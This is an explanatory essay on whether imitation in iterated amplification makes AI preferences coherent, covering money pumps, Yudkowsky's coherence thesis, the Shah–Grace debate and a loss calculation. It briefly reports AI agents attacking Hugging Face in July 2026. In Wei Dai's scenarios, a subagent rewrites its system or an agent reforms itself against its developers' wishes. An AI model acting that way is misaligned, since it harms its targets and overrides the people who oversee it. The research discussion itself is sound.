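# Does imitation in iterated amplification push AI systems toward coherent preferences?

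## What is iterated amplification, and when are preferences coherent?

Iterated amplification trains an AI system to imitate an overseer, who is a human working with copies of an earlier version of the system. The question is whether this imitation pushes the system toward preferences that nobody can exploit, or merely copies any contradictions in the overseer's preferences.

To train a system, developers need a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. In Go, a program can do this because the rules determine who has won, and for labelling photographs, people can supply the labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks where neither method works, such as making economic policy or designing a transit system. One person cannot do such a task well or reliably judge whether a machine has, and the real-world results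 take years to arrive. Iterated amplification therefore lets the person get help from the model being trained.

### One round of the loop

A round begins with a human, H, and the current model, A[n], where n counts the rounds so far. H receives a question and answers it with the help of several copies of A[n]. This step is amplification, and Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for the human and the copies together. They are the overseer. In the next step, distillation, developers train one fast model to give the answers that the overseer gave. Stuart Armstrong, a critic of the scheme, puts the round in a single line in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018):

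A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The new model then serves as the assistant in the next round. The human's role stays the same throughout, and only the assistants change.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of what happens inside the brackets. Someone asks H which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H first asks smaller questions about how useful each design is, what it costs in total, and what could go wrong with it. A separate copy of A[n] answers each question. Suppose the copies report that the first design would carry a third more passengers, would cost a fifth more, and depends on a tunnel that may open late (the figures are invented). H may ask another question or two, such as what a year's delay would cost, and then answers that the first design is better.

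The training example consists of the original question and that final answer, without the smaller questions and their answers. A[n+1] therefore learns to answer the original question directly, and may reach the answer in a quite different way. In the 2018 implementation, Christiano and colleagues also used the full transcript to train a second model to predict H's decisions. This model then produced the training examples in H's place, which saved the expert a great deal of time.

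Preferences come in at the last step, where H combines the answers. H can't tell from the copies' reports whether a third more passengers are worth a fifth more money and the risk of a late tunnel. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments, and they hope the model will learn those judgments while it learns to do the task.

The loop makes progress only if the overseer is better than the model alone, though it need not be much better. According to Christiano and colleagues, a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy still provides something worth imitating. At the start, the model answers at random, H ignores it, and the model learns from H. After that the overseer grows quickly. If H always consults two copies, A[0] contributes nothing, and every distillation is perfect, then A[1] answers as one person would, A[2] as three people would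 (one person with two such assistants), and A[3] as seven would. In general, A[n] answers as 2ⁿ − 1 people would, according to a comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme.

Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves, a slow search through possible continuations improves on them, and training then teaches the network to predict the search's results. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. Christiano and colleagues accept the comparison but point out a difference that matters a lot for coherence. AlphaGo Zero has an external score, since losing a game counts against a policy regardless of what anyone thinks of its moves. Iterated amplification has no such score, so its goal is defined only by how the human breaks questions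 down and combines the answers.

### The limit of the loop, and the first experiments

If the rounds continued forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). The recursive name describes the structure, in which a human answers questions with the help of assistants, each of whom is a human with the same kind of assistants, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning a model that already gives the answers a human consulting it would give. Further training would leave such a model unchanged. Reaching HCH would take infinite data, model size and training time, so it serves as an idealisation for reasoning about the scheme.

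The recursion also has to end, so the humans have to pass down smaller questions than the ones they receive. If each human in the tree passes the question down unchanged, nobody answers it, and many different sets of answers would count as fixed points. Even with smaller questions, a fixed point guarantees only that the model and the human consulting it agree on each question. The answers to "buses or trams?", "trams or metro?" and "metro or buses?" might still not fit into one ranking.

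Distillation can instead train the model to maximise the overseer's approval of its answers. Hubinger shows that this version in general approaches a different limit than imitation does. What follows is about imitation unless another method is named.

The experiments of 2018 were small. Christiano and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five toy problems:

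- applying a permutation of 64 elements many times over;
- evaluating a variable at the end of a chain of assignments;
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards;
- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph of 64 vertices and 128 edges;
- finding the label of the tree that contains a given point.

A hard-coded algorithm replaced the human. For example, to apply a permutation 2k times, it queried the model for the result of k applications, then for the result of applying the permutation k more times to that output. The paper calls the training supervised learning, but the targets were the amplified system's answers, so it was distillation by imitation in the sense used here.

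The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Its expert, a hard-coded algorithm, supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described the idea as in its very early stages and said that no human had yet taken part. Researchers have since tried other ways to get a strong model from weaker teachers. *EnsemW2S* (2025), for instance, combines several weak models into one supervisor for a stronger model, a method related to iterated amplification that does not test it.

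All five tasks had correct answers, so the results provide no evidence about preferences. In the shortest-path task, when the model named a first step that was not next to the starting point, the hard-coded algorithm detected the error by checking the graph and returned a question mark instead of an answer. H has nothing comparable to check when deciding whether a city should prefer cheap trains to frequent ones.

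### Preferences and the money pump

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it takes X when it could have had either, and the preference is strong enough to matter if the agent will pay to switch from Y to X. For a model that only answers questions, the choice is its answer to "which of these two?", whether or not the model wants anything. The options have to be defined carefully. A commuter who pays to travel to the office every morning and home every evening doesn't have contradictory preferences, because "the office at nine" and "the office at midnight" are different options.

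Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. With three options and a strict choice between every pair, eight patterns of choice are possible. Six are rankings and two are cycles.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains the problem with cyclic preferences using a taxi passenger, a variant of an example by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, she pays $50 to ride to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. She is back where she began with $150 less, and her preferences would lead her to make the same trip again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money.

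The argument assumes, as Arbital states openly, that the passenger's preference for money is itself coherent. If she did not mind losing $150, or enjoyed the rides for their own sake, she would lose nothing she cared about by going around the loop. Given the assumption, she has followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, since staying in Berkeley would have left her in the same city with more money. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that she could avoid paying to go in circles by following any consistent ordering of the options, and that the argument does not pick out one ordering as the right one.

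Cycles are the simplest kind of conflict, but there are others. Arbital also builds a money pump from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with both preferences holds the 10% gamble and pays a penny to swap it for the 9% one. Two ten-sided dice decide the outcome, and the first comes up nine, the only result that lets either gamble win. The choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to swap back, having spent two pennies to end up with the original gamble. Preferences are coherent when they contain no cycle and no other conflict that would let someone take resources from the agent for nothing.

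*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an exact test of coherence for one common kind of data, the choices of a shopper, or a language model acting as one, who divides a budget among goods at varying prices. Buying basket x when basket y was also affordable reveals a preference for x over y, and such preferences link into chains. The data pass if, whenever a chain leads from x to y, the shopper never bought y at prices where x would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that choices pass this test exactly when some utility function, which gives each basket a numerical score, accounts for all of them.

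Economists have several ways to measure how incoherent preferences are. The critical cost efficiency index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much one must tighten the budgets to remove the contradictions, with 1 meaning no tightening. Money-pump indices estimate how much money an adversary could extract by exploiting the contradictions. Andrews also suggests testing a model within one fixed role, because a model that plays a cautious pensioner in one conversation and a gambler in the next has not obviously contradicted itself.

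### Coherence pressure

Many discussions conflate the claim that a trained model turned out coherent with the claim that training favoured coherence. A model's policy is the complete rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Training favours coherence, or exerts coherence pressure, when it gives an exploitable policy a worse expected score than an otherwise similar policy that is not exploitable.

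In the taxi example, suppose one policy accepts all three rides, and a second is identical except that it refuses the third ride, from San Jose to Berkeley. Training scores each policy by the money it has left, and a driver keeps offering rides around the loop. After ten circuits, the first policy has lost $1,500. The second stopped in San Jose after two rides and has lost only $100, so this training exerts coherence pressure. If the driver never offers the third ride during training, both policies lose $100 and earn the same score. The first policy's preferences are still cyclic, but training does not penalize them.

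Developers can also deliberately train models toward coherent preferences. Andrews proposes giving models synthetic choice problems during training and penalising them in proportion to their inconsistency, for example by 1 minus the efficiency index. This requires no human labels, because the test compares the model's choices only with one another.

People disagree about whether ordinary training has a similar effect. Arbital argues that strong and general optimisation will tend to remove behaviour as plainly wasteful as the taxi loop. But an imitation loss measures only how far the model's answer probabilities are from the overseer's, with no term for money lost. A faithful copy of a consistent overseer will also be consistent, so testing whether training favours coherence or only resemblance to the overseer requires an overseer whose answers conflict.

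Such overseers are common. Arbital notes that psychologists can reliably get people to reverse their preferences in the lab, and Armstrong describes human preferences as underdefined, contradictory and open to manipulation. He expects H to settle the contradictions without any principle, through whatever choices H happens to make along the way. In the transit example, H might prefer trams to buses for their reliability, buses to a metro for their cost, and a metro to trams for its capacity, if each comparison brings a different consideration to mind. Each judgment would enter the training data as a separate, reasonable-looking example.

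### Coherent, goal-directed and capable

A coherent policy makes choices that are consistent with one another. Coherence is easy to confuse with goal-directedness, which means selecting outputs for their consequences, and with capability, which means doing tasks well. People arguing about advanced AI often shift from one of these properties to another without saying so.

The taxi passenger is goal-directed, since she takes each ride to get somewhere she prefers, but her preferences are incoherent. A system can also be coherent without being goal-directed. A program that always recommends whichever transit design comes first in the alphabet has a consistent ranking, so nobody could pump money out of it, but it ignores what happens after it answers. Hubinger similarly distinguishes a model that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, from one that chooses its output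 by the consequences. Training by imitation sets a standard of the first kind, but that alone does not guarantee that the resulting model works that way internally.

Coherence and capability are also separate properties. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, divided budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. The tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. But even a high score on a harder test wouldn't imply that GPT-3.5 was better than those people at planning a transit system. People who design good transit systems are also subject to the same preference reversals as everyone else.

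Coherence also doesn't determine which goals a policy pursues. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test of consistency while acting on terrible beliefs and values. Similarly, removing the cycle from H's verdicts on trams, buses and a metro could make any of the three the winner, and consistency gives no reason to build one over the others.

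## Why would training remove incoherent preferences at all?

Some kinds of training clearly score exploitable policies lower than similar unexploitable ones. On his Arbital page "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent", Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the much broader claim that a process strong and general enough to produce a highly capable agent will, by default, also remove any contradictions in it that humans could have predicted. He put the probability of this thesis at 85% and described an exception that might cover iterated amplification.

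### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that contradictory preferences lead to actions that leave the agent worse off, as in the taxi loop and the Allais gambles. Yudkowsky generalises from these examples using a family of results in decision theory. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent whose choices between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

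The post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the generalisation and treats it as an error that has stood for more than a decade. It argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. The taxi passenger's round trip is a dominated strategy whether or not such a theorem exists, so cycles like hers are a problem either way.

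Yudkowsky claims that strong and general optimisation tends to eliminate behaviour when a clearly visible alternative would do better. This can happen without anyone recognising the behaviour as irrational, as long as it produces a plain loss in a particular case and something in the process responds to losses. An agent that plans ahead would prefer to keep its money, reinforcement learning would reinforce the policy that kept it, and a fitness test would give that policy a higher score. Yudkowsky limits the claim to cases where other things are equal and the fix doesn't take too much computation.

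A small calculation shows how outcome-graded training does this in the taxi example. Suppose a policy always accepts the rides from Berkeley to San Francisco and from San Francisco to San Jose, but accepts the ride back to Berkeley only with probability p. The driver keeps offering the next ride until the policy refuses one, and training scores the policy by the money it has left. The first two rides cost $100. With probability p the policy then pays another $50 and is back at the start, facing the same expected bill again. The expected bill C is therefore

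C = 100 + p(50 + C), which gives C = (100 + 50p) / (1 − p).

When p is 0.9, the expected bill is $1,450. It falls to $250 when p is 0.5 and to $100 when p is 0. The slope of C is 150 / (1 − p)², which is positive for every p below 1, so any small reduction in p improves the expected score. The slope is steepest when the policy is close to a perfect cycle. As long as the policy sometimes refuses the ride, reinforcement learning can make refusals more frequent because they score better, without needing a definition of transitivity.

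The policy would score even higher if it also refused the first ride and stayed in Berkeley, which costs nothing. Grading by money breaks the cycle without establishing which city the passenger likes best.

The third premise is that perfect consistency would take more computation than any real agent has, so Yudkowsky expects some contradictions to remain. In his example, an agent estimates how likely a theorem is to be true. Someone then asks about the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it. Thinking about the lemma makes the theorem look more plausible, so the agent might say 40% for the theorem alone and, a moment later, 60% for both (the figures are invented). The theorem and lemma together can't be more likely than the theorem alone, but the agent never held the two estimates at the same time.

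Because of cases like this, Yudkowsky limits his prediction to specific contradictions that humans could predict. If a human can work out that an agent will make a large mistake of this kind, the agent can do the same computation and avoid it. The last step, which he calls implicit, is that people who can't predict any particular contradiction should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knows of no relevant case where this step fails, but accepts that there might be one.

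He also lists several ways the argument could fail. Contradictions that do the agent no harm might survive, because removing them would not be worth even a little computation. The argument may not apply at all to some unusual mind designs. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself, and such a system might stay incoherent. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability to the separate claim that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been produced by strong, general optimisation. He advises developers not to rely on coherence for safety unless they have another safeguard.

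### The exception that imitation might fit

Yudkowsky's most relevant exception concerns the type of optimisation. Some kind of training might be strong enough to produce a highly advanced agent yet certain to overlook a particular form of incoherence, so the agent could end up with it. He adds that the agent's own reasoning must also tolerate the contradiction, because otherwise the agent would modify itself to remove it.

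Imitation of an overseer may fall under this exception, but only if the imitation loss leaves the overseer's contradictions in place, imitation can produce a highly capable system, and that system doesn't then remove the contradictions itself. If all three hold, Yudkowsky's prediction fails, and a developer who knew of H's preference cycle over trams, buses and a metro could predict the same cycle in the finished model.

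### Does coherence rule anything out?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence by itself doesn't rule out any behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a), where h is the history of the world so far and a is the next action. U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximises the expected value of U.

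The construction needs a change when an episode can end early, because a policy might depart from the original once, lose one point, avoid the ending and collect more points afterwards. To prevent this, U has to stay at 0 for the rest of the episode after the first departure.

The taxi passenger is also coherent by this method. She earns a point for each ride and nothing for refusing one, so after ten circuits she has the highest possible score, even though she has lost $1,500. Katja Grace (2021) makes the same point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home again because he wanted a short visit.

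The construction works because it assigns value to histories instead of snapshots of the world. If the passenger cares only about where she is and how much money she has, and always prefers more money in the same city, then being in Berkeley with $850 is worse for her than being there with $1,000. Her loop is then inconsistent with any utility function over snapshots. Shah accepts this but says that nothing in the mathematics requires an AI system's preferences to be about snapshots. Anyone who assumes the preferences are about snapshots needs a further reason, such as a fact about how people will build the system.

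Shah was criticising an argument that goes from intelligence alone to danger. It says that a superintelligent agent will be rational, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an expected utility maximiser will seek power. One of his counterexamples is a robot that twitches at random. The robot maximises some utility function, but it has no plans and nobody could sensibly claim to have exploited it. In the comments under Grace's essay, Shah explained that he doesn't object to the argument if we assume that the agent cares about fairly simple things. He denies only that intelligence guarantees this, and he gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of a system that may not care about anything. Rob Bensinger suggested that Shah retitle his own essay "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something".

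In a 2026 exchange in the comments under Shah's essay, one commenter argued that the objection misses how the original argument works in practice. In almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles get worse grades. An agent could in principle overwhelmingly prefer histories full of circular trades, but this training would remove that preference. The commenter says that natural selection has done the same to animals, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 succeeded for the same reason. The attack is weak evidence that training removes circular preferences, since agents can pursue one outcome effectively while holding contradictory preferences about others.

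People who replied agreed that such training has this effect but said that it supplies a premise the original argument lacked. One respondent divided the argument into two parts. The first must show why outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second draws conclusions about what a highly competent agent of that kind will do. An agent might instead want to avoid all planning and act at random, and being more competent at this would not make it pursue outcomes. The respondent accepted outcome-graded training as a valid reason for an agent to care about outcomes, and noted that developers already train models this way, especially with rewards that a program can check. The respondent strongly expected powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no proof that they must.

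In the taxi example, the developers choose the score, and it falls by $150 per circuit whatever utility function someone could write down for the passenger. Shah's construction therefore doesn't protect her cycle from training on that score. But distillation by imitation doesn't score the model on outcomes, so anyone who expects it to remove cycles needs another reason. Perhaps no system can become highly capable without being graded on outcomes, but that is a separate claim.

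### Three routes to coherence

Grace thinks that Shah's construction shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of any behaviour to zero. Coherence could still make some behaviour much less likely, and forecasts about AI depend on likelihood. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

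Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It first offers to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then by its own standards it is giving away a dollar a week and has a reason to change.

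Grace describes two couples in parked cars to show that inner conflict can be real even when behaviour doesn't reveal it. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

She sees three main routes by which an incentive for coherence could change an AI system:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.
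- Its makers, or a selection process aimed at success, make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

In iterated amplification, self-reform could happen if H and the copies notice a conflict while working out an answer, or if the distilled model detects one in its own preferences. Pressure from makers and selection would have to come from the training loss, or from developers who check models for consistency and keep the better ones. Competition would act after training, if customers or resources went to rival systems with fewer contradictions. Any one of these could be enough to remove incoherent preferences, so showing that the imitation loss doesn't penalize cycles would answer only part of the question.

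Grace discusses only self-reform in detail. She expects the other two routes to work similarly but says she hasn't thought them through. This gap matters here because a model's makers are the ones who distill it, and their reasons may differ from the model's. In one of her examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may have a consistent rule that balls are worth more on Tuesdays. You still have a reason to change the AI, because together you have done worse than you could have.

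She also thinks that if an agent values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, reform will probably lead it to settle on a figure such as twelve and otherwise stay much as it was. It is unlikely to start preferring some elaborate sequence of purchases that happens to justify its past choices. This applies better to inconsistent prices than to cycles such as H's preferences about trams, buses and a metro, which have no midpoint to settle on.

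Nobody knows how strong these incentives are. Grace points out that humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that engineers have often built machines that quickly do what evolution took ages to achieve. She isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own lights, want to reform, but she assumes it would. A commenter under Grace's essay adds that an agent may find an easy way to avoid one money pump, which reduces the pressure to change its other preferences. For example, the taxi passenger could learn never to take a taxi out of San Jose but still pay to make the same trip by train.

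Grace and Shah ended up largely in agreement. They distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, meaning it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, from one that strongly has goals and pursues them consistently and effectively. Shah accepts that coherence gives the first kind of agent a reason to become more like the second, though he doesn't know how strong the effect is. He thinks the argument is weaker at the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. Grace thinks the pull toward coherence probably disappears in a system with no goals at all. She then summarized the dispute in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved. The summary includes his point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

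Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objects that Grace's reply depends on preferences inside the agent, and that neither she nor anyone else has explained what those are. Her closest attempt at a definition, in a footnote, is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo therefore says he doesn't know what it means to claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become maximisers of expected utility, rather than calling the claim false.

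Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game, who dies when the points run out. Proving theorems about health points in a game wouldn't show that real people have them, even though people do die when they suffer enough damage. Nor would it show that a surgeon could design an artificial liver by trying to maximise health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said the concept wouldn't help design a liver because it has no clear meaning at the level of cells and tissues.

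Ngo's doubt is most serious for the self-reform route, where the agent has to find a conflict among its own preferences and care about it. It matters less for training, because a developer doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside the model to see that its answers form a cycle, or to compare the scores of a policy that gives those answers and one that doesn't.

### How the thesis could fail

Wei Dai treats Yudkowsky's thesis as having exceptions and describes three ways it could be false. He adds a caveat to each, and these caveats often reintroduce one of Grace's routes.

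No process can train or test an agent in every environment, and an agent that behaves coherently in familiar situations may not in very different ones. Jessica Taylor has made a related point about training in episodes. When a new episode resembles the training episodes, one should expect the policy to act like a rational maximiser of its score, because training would have favoured a policy that did so over one that didn't. This reasoning weakens as the new episode differs more from the old ones. A preference cycle that training never tests, like the taxi passenger's when no driver offers the third ride, can therefore survive, and someone could exploit it later.

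Wei Dai cautions that training on a wide enough range of situations may produce an agent that explicitly maximises expected utility. It would keep doing so in new situations, but its utility function there might be very hard to predict. He suggests that humans are an example. Such an agent would be coherent outside its training range but might pursue a goal that nobody chose.

Coherence may also take too much computation. Eric Drexler has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimising them to use few computing resources. If computation is scarce, tolerating some incoherent behaviour will often use less of it than removing that behaviour would. Yudkowsky allows for this with his condition that the resources required be reasonable. However, a shortage of resources can also favour coherence, because storing a separate verdict for every pair of 100 options takes 4,950 entries, while a ranking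 takes only 100.

The method works only if people treat computation as more expensive than it is, because its real price keeps falling and will eventually be very low. Developers who ignored the artificial price could often build a more competitive system. They would receive most of the benefit, while other people would share the risk. If everyone held back for safety, the first developer to stop would gain a huge advantage.

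In Wei Dai's remaining case, the process that shapes the agent keeps the incoherence. The people in charge may have contradictory values and not know how to resolve them, or may know of no acceptable or safe resolution. Peter Eckersley, for example, proposed that an AI system could handle moral uncertainty by randomly assigning each decision to one of several subagents, each representing a moral theory. The system might then follow one theory in the morning and a conflicting one in the afternoon. Its programmers would have chosen this design because they knew of no acceptable way to pick one theory for every decision.

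This case is the closest to iterated amplification. Developers who want a model to reflect H's judgment may have no acceptable basis for deciding whether trams, buses or a metro should rank first, and copying all three verdicts lets them avoid deciding. Unlike Eckersley's programmers, they may not know that the verdicts form a cycle.

Wei Dai warns that the agent may decide to become coherent anyway, and not necessarily in a way that its developers would endorse. In Eckersley's system, one subagent could use its turn to rewrite the whole system in favour of its own theory, or several could agree to merge. If contradictions cost enough money in a market with several strong systems, competition might also force developers to build a coherent one against their wishes.

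## What does the imitation loss reward when the overseer contradicts itself?

The imitation loss rewards a model for giving the overseer's answers as often as the overseer gives them. If H prefers trams to buses, buses to a metro and a metro to trams, a model that reproduces all three preferences gets the best possible score, and one that replaces them with a ranking scores worse. But trained models are never exact copies, and some outperform the overseers they imitate, so a cycle could still disappear during training.

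### What the loss measures

Suppose the overseer gives answer y to question x with probability p(y|x), and the student, meaning the model in training, gives it with probability q(y|x). For every answer the overseer gives, training charges the student −ln q(y|x), which is small if the student gave that answer a high probability. The average charge for a question is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

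−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The part −Σ p ln p is the overseer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the overseer's answers are. The student cannot change it. The part Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the overseer to the student. It is never negative and is zero only when the student gives every answer with the same probability as the overseer, so an exact copy has the lowest possible loss.

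*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same fact to a model that learns from many experts. The model that minimises cross-entropy reproduces the average of the experts' answer probabilities, provided it has unlimited data and can learn any function.

The imitation loss has no term for money lost and no term that connects one question with another. Training adds up the loss on each question separately, so the total includes no extra penalty for a preference cycle, which only appears when three answers are taken together.

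The direction of each training step shows the same thing. For a question with two possible answers, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds is q − p. If the overseer picks a metro over trams 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and the student 70% (q = 0.7), training pushes the student toward 80%, even though this comparison completes the cycle. In the taxi example, grading by money always lowered the passenger's acceptance of the last ride, whereas imitation raises or lowers it toward the overseer's rate.

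### A cycle with numbers

A hypothetical overseer compares options A, B and C in separate conversations, and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. The excess loss is the KL divergence part of the cross-entropy, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). An exact copy of the overseer has an excess loss of zero.

One coherent competitor is a Bradley–Terry student, which gives each option a single utility u and picks X over Y with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(u_X − u_Y)). The reward models that developers use to train chatbots usually have this form. The best-fitting utilities must give each option the same expected number of wins as the overseer does. A wins 80% of the time against B and 20% of the time against C, which makes one win in two comparisons, and the same is true of B and C. The best fit therefore gives all three options the same utility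 and answers every question 50:50. Its excess loss per comparison is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193 nats.

Another competitor ranks A above B above C and follows this ranking 80% of the time. It matches the overseer on two of the comparisons but has an excess loss of about 0.832 nats on C against A, which averages to 0.277 nats over the three comparisons.

To compare these scores with exploitability, suppose each student starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, at $50 per swap, repeating the cycle until the student refuses.

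| Student | A over B | B over C | C over A | Average excess loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | $200 |
| Equal utilities | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.193 nats | $50 |
| Ranking A, B, C | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.277 nats | $28 |

Training on money would put these students in exactly the opposite order from training by imitation. For this overseer, the imitation loss penalises coherence.

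The penalty is large enough that the overseer's answers to about 36 comparisons would typically favour the exact copy over the equal-utilities student by 1,000 to 1 as their source.

A student could also pick a ranking at random at the start of each conversation and stick to it. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the overseer's three verdicts, so this student can match the verdicts at most two thirds of the time on average. It does best by choosing equally often among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which gives an excess loss of about 0.044 nats. This is much lower than the loss from holding one set of utilities, but the exact copy's loss is lower still.

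The result reverses when the overseer is consistent, because the loss is lower for whichever student more closely resembles the overseer. If the overseer ranked A, B and C with 80% firmness, the ranking student would have no excess loss and the cyclic student would have an excess loss of 0.277 nats.

### Random slips and real cycles

A trained model's output depends on both the probabilities it assigns to answers and the rule developers choose for selecting one. The model can sample answers in proportion to their probabilities or always give the most likely one. Lowering a setting called temperature moves the model from the first rule towards the second by favouring more likely answers.

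Consider an overseer who has a true ranking of A, B and C but makes random slips, and so gives the right verdict on each pair only 70% of the time. Three answers form a cycle if the overseer gets A over B and B over C right but A over C wrong, or makes the opposite mistakes. The probability is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

An exact copy that samples its answers also produces a cycle 21% of the time. If the copy always gives its most likely answer instead, it never produces a cycle, because those answers are all correct.

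The 80% cycle is a case of systematic incoherence, where the overseer's most likely answers conflict with one another. A sampling copy produces a cyclic triple with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, while a copy that always gives its most likely answer produces one 100% of the time. A trader could repeatedly take money from the second copy until it had none left. At an intermediate temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the probability of a cyclic triple falls from 21% to 13% for a copy of the overseer with random slips, but rises from 52% to 83% for a copy of the cyclic overseer.

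Both copies have the same training loss regardless of how they select their answers. The selection rule, not the loss, removes the accidental cycles and makes the systematic one more consistent.

Always giving the most likely answer can also remove variation that people want. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a toy example in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to fussy clients. A client might want plenty of vegetarian options on two nights out of three, and quit once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other pattern than under that one. A student that always gave the most likely answer would choose a restaurant with plenty of vegetarian options every night, and this client would quit after at most 12 recommendations. The answer probabilities alone don't show whether an overseer who chooses A 70% of the time is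 making mistakes or wants variety.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the selection rule in chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in human games on Lichess, using only games by players below a rating limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500 when the sampling temperature was low, so that they nearly always chose the most likely move. The models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. If a model samples from the average of its experts, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best one.

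Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is often sound. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, which left fewer individual errors to cancel out.

They also prove that a student can outperform a single expert who sometimes answers at random. This is closer to the case of one overseer, but the proof assumes that the random answers are spread evenly over all possible answers. If H reliably prefers a metro to trams because capacity comes to mind, that verdict isn't random in this way.

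In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with invented facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew a fifth of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose the most likely answer, but did little better than a single expert when it sampled. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote doesn't help. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't.

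These students had many teachers, whereas Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong pretrained models on the labels of a single weaker model. On language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what the student could achieve with correct labels. On predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to the comparisons considered here, students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap.

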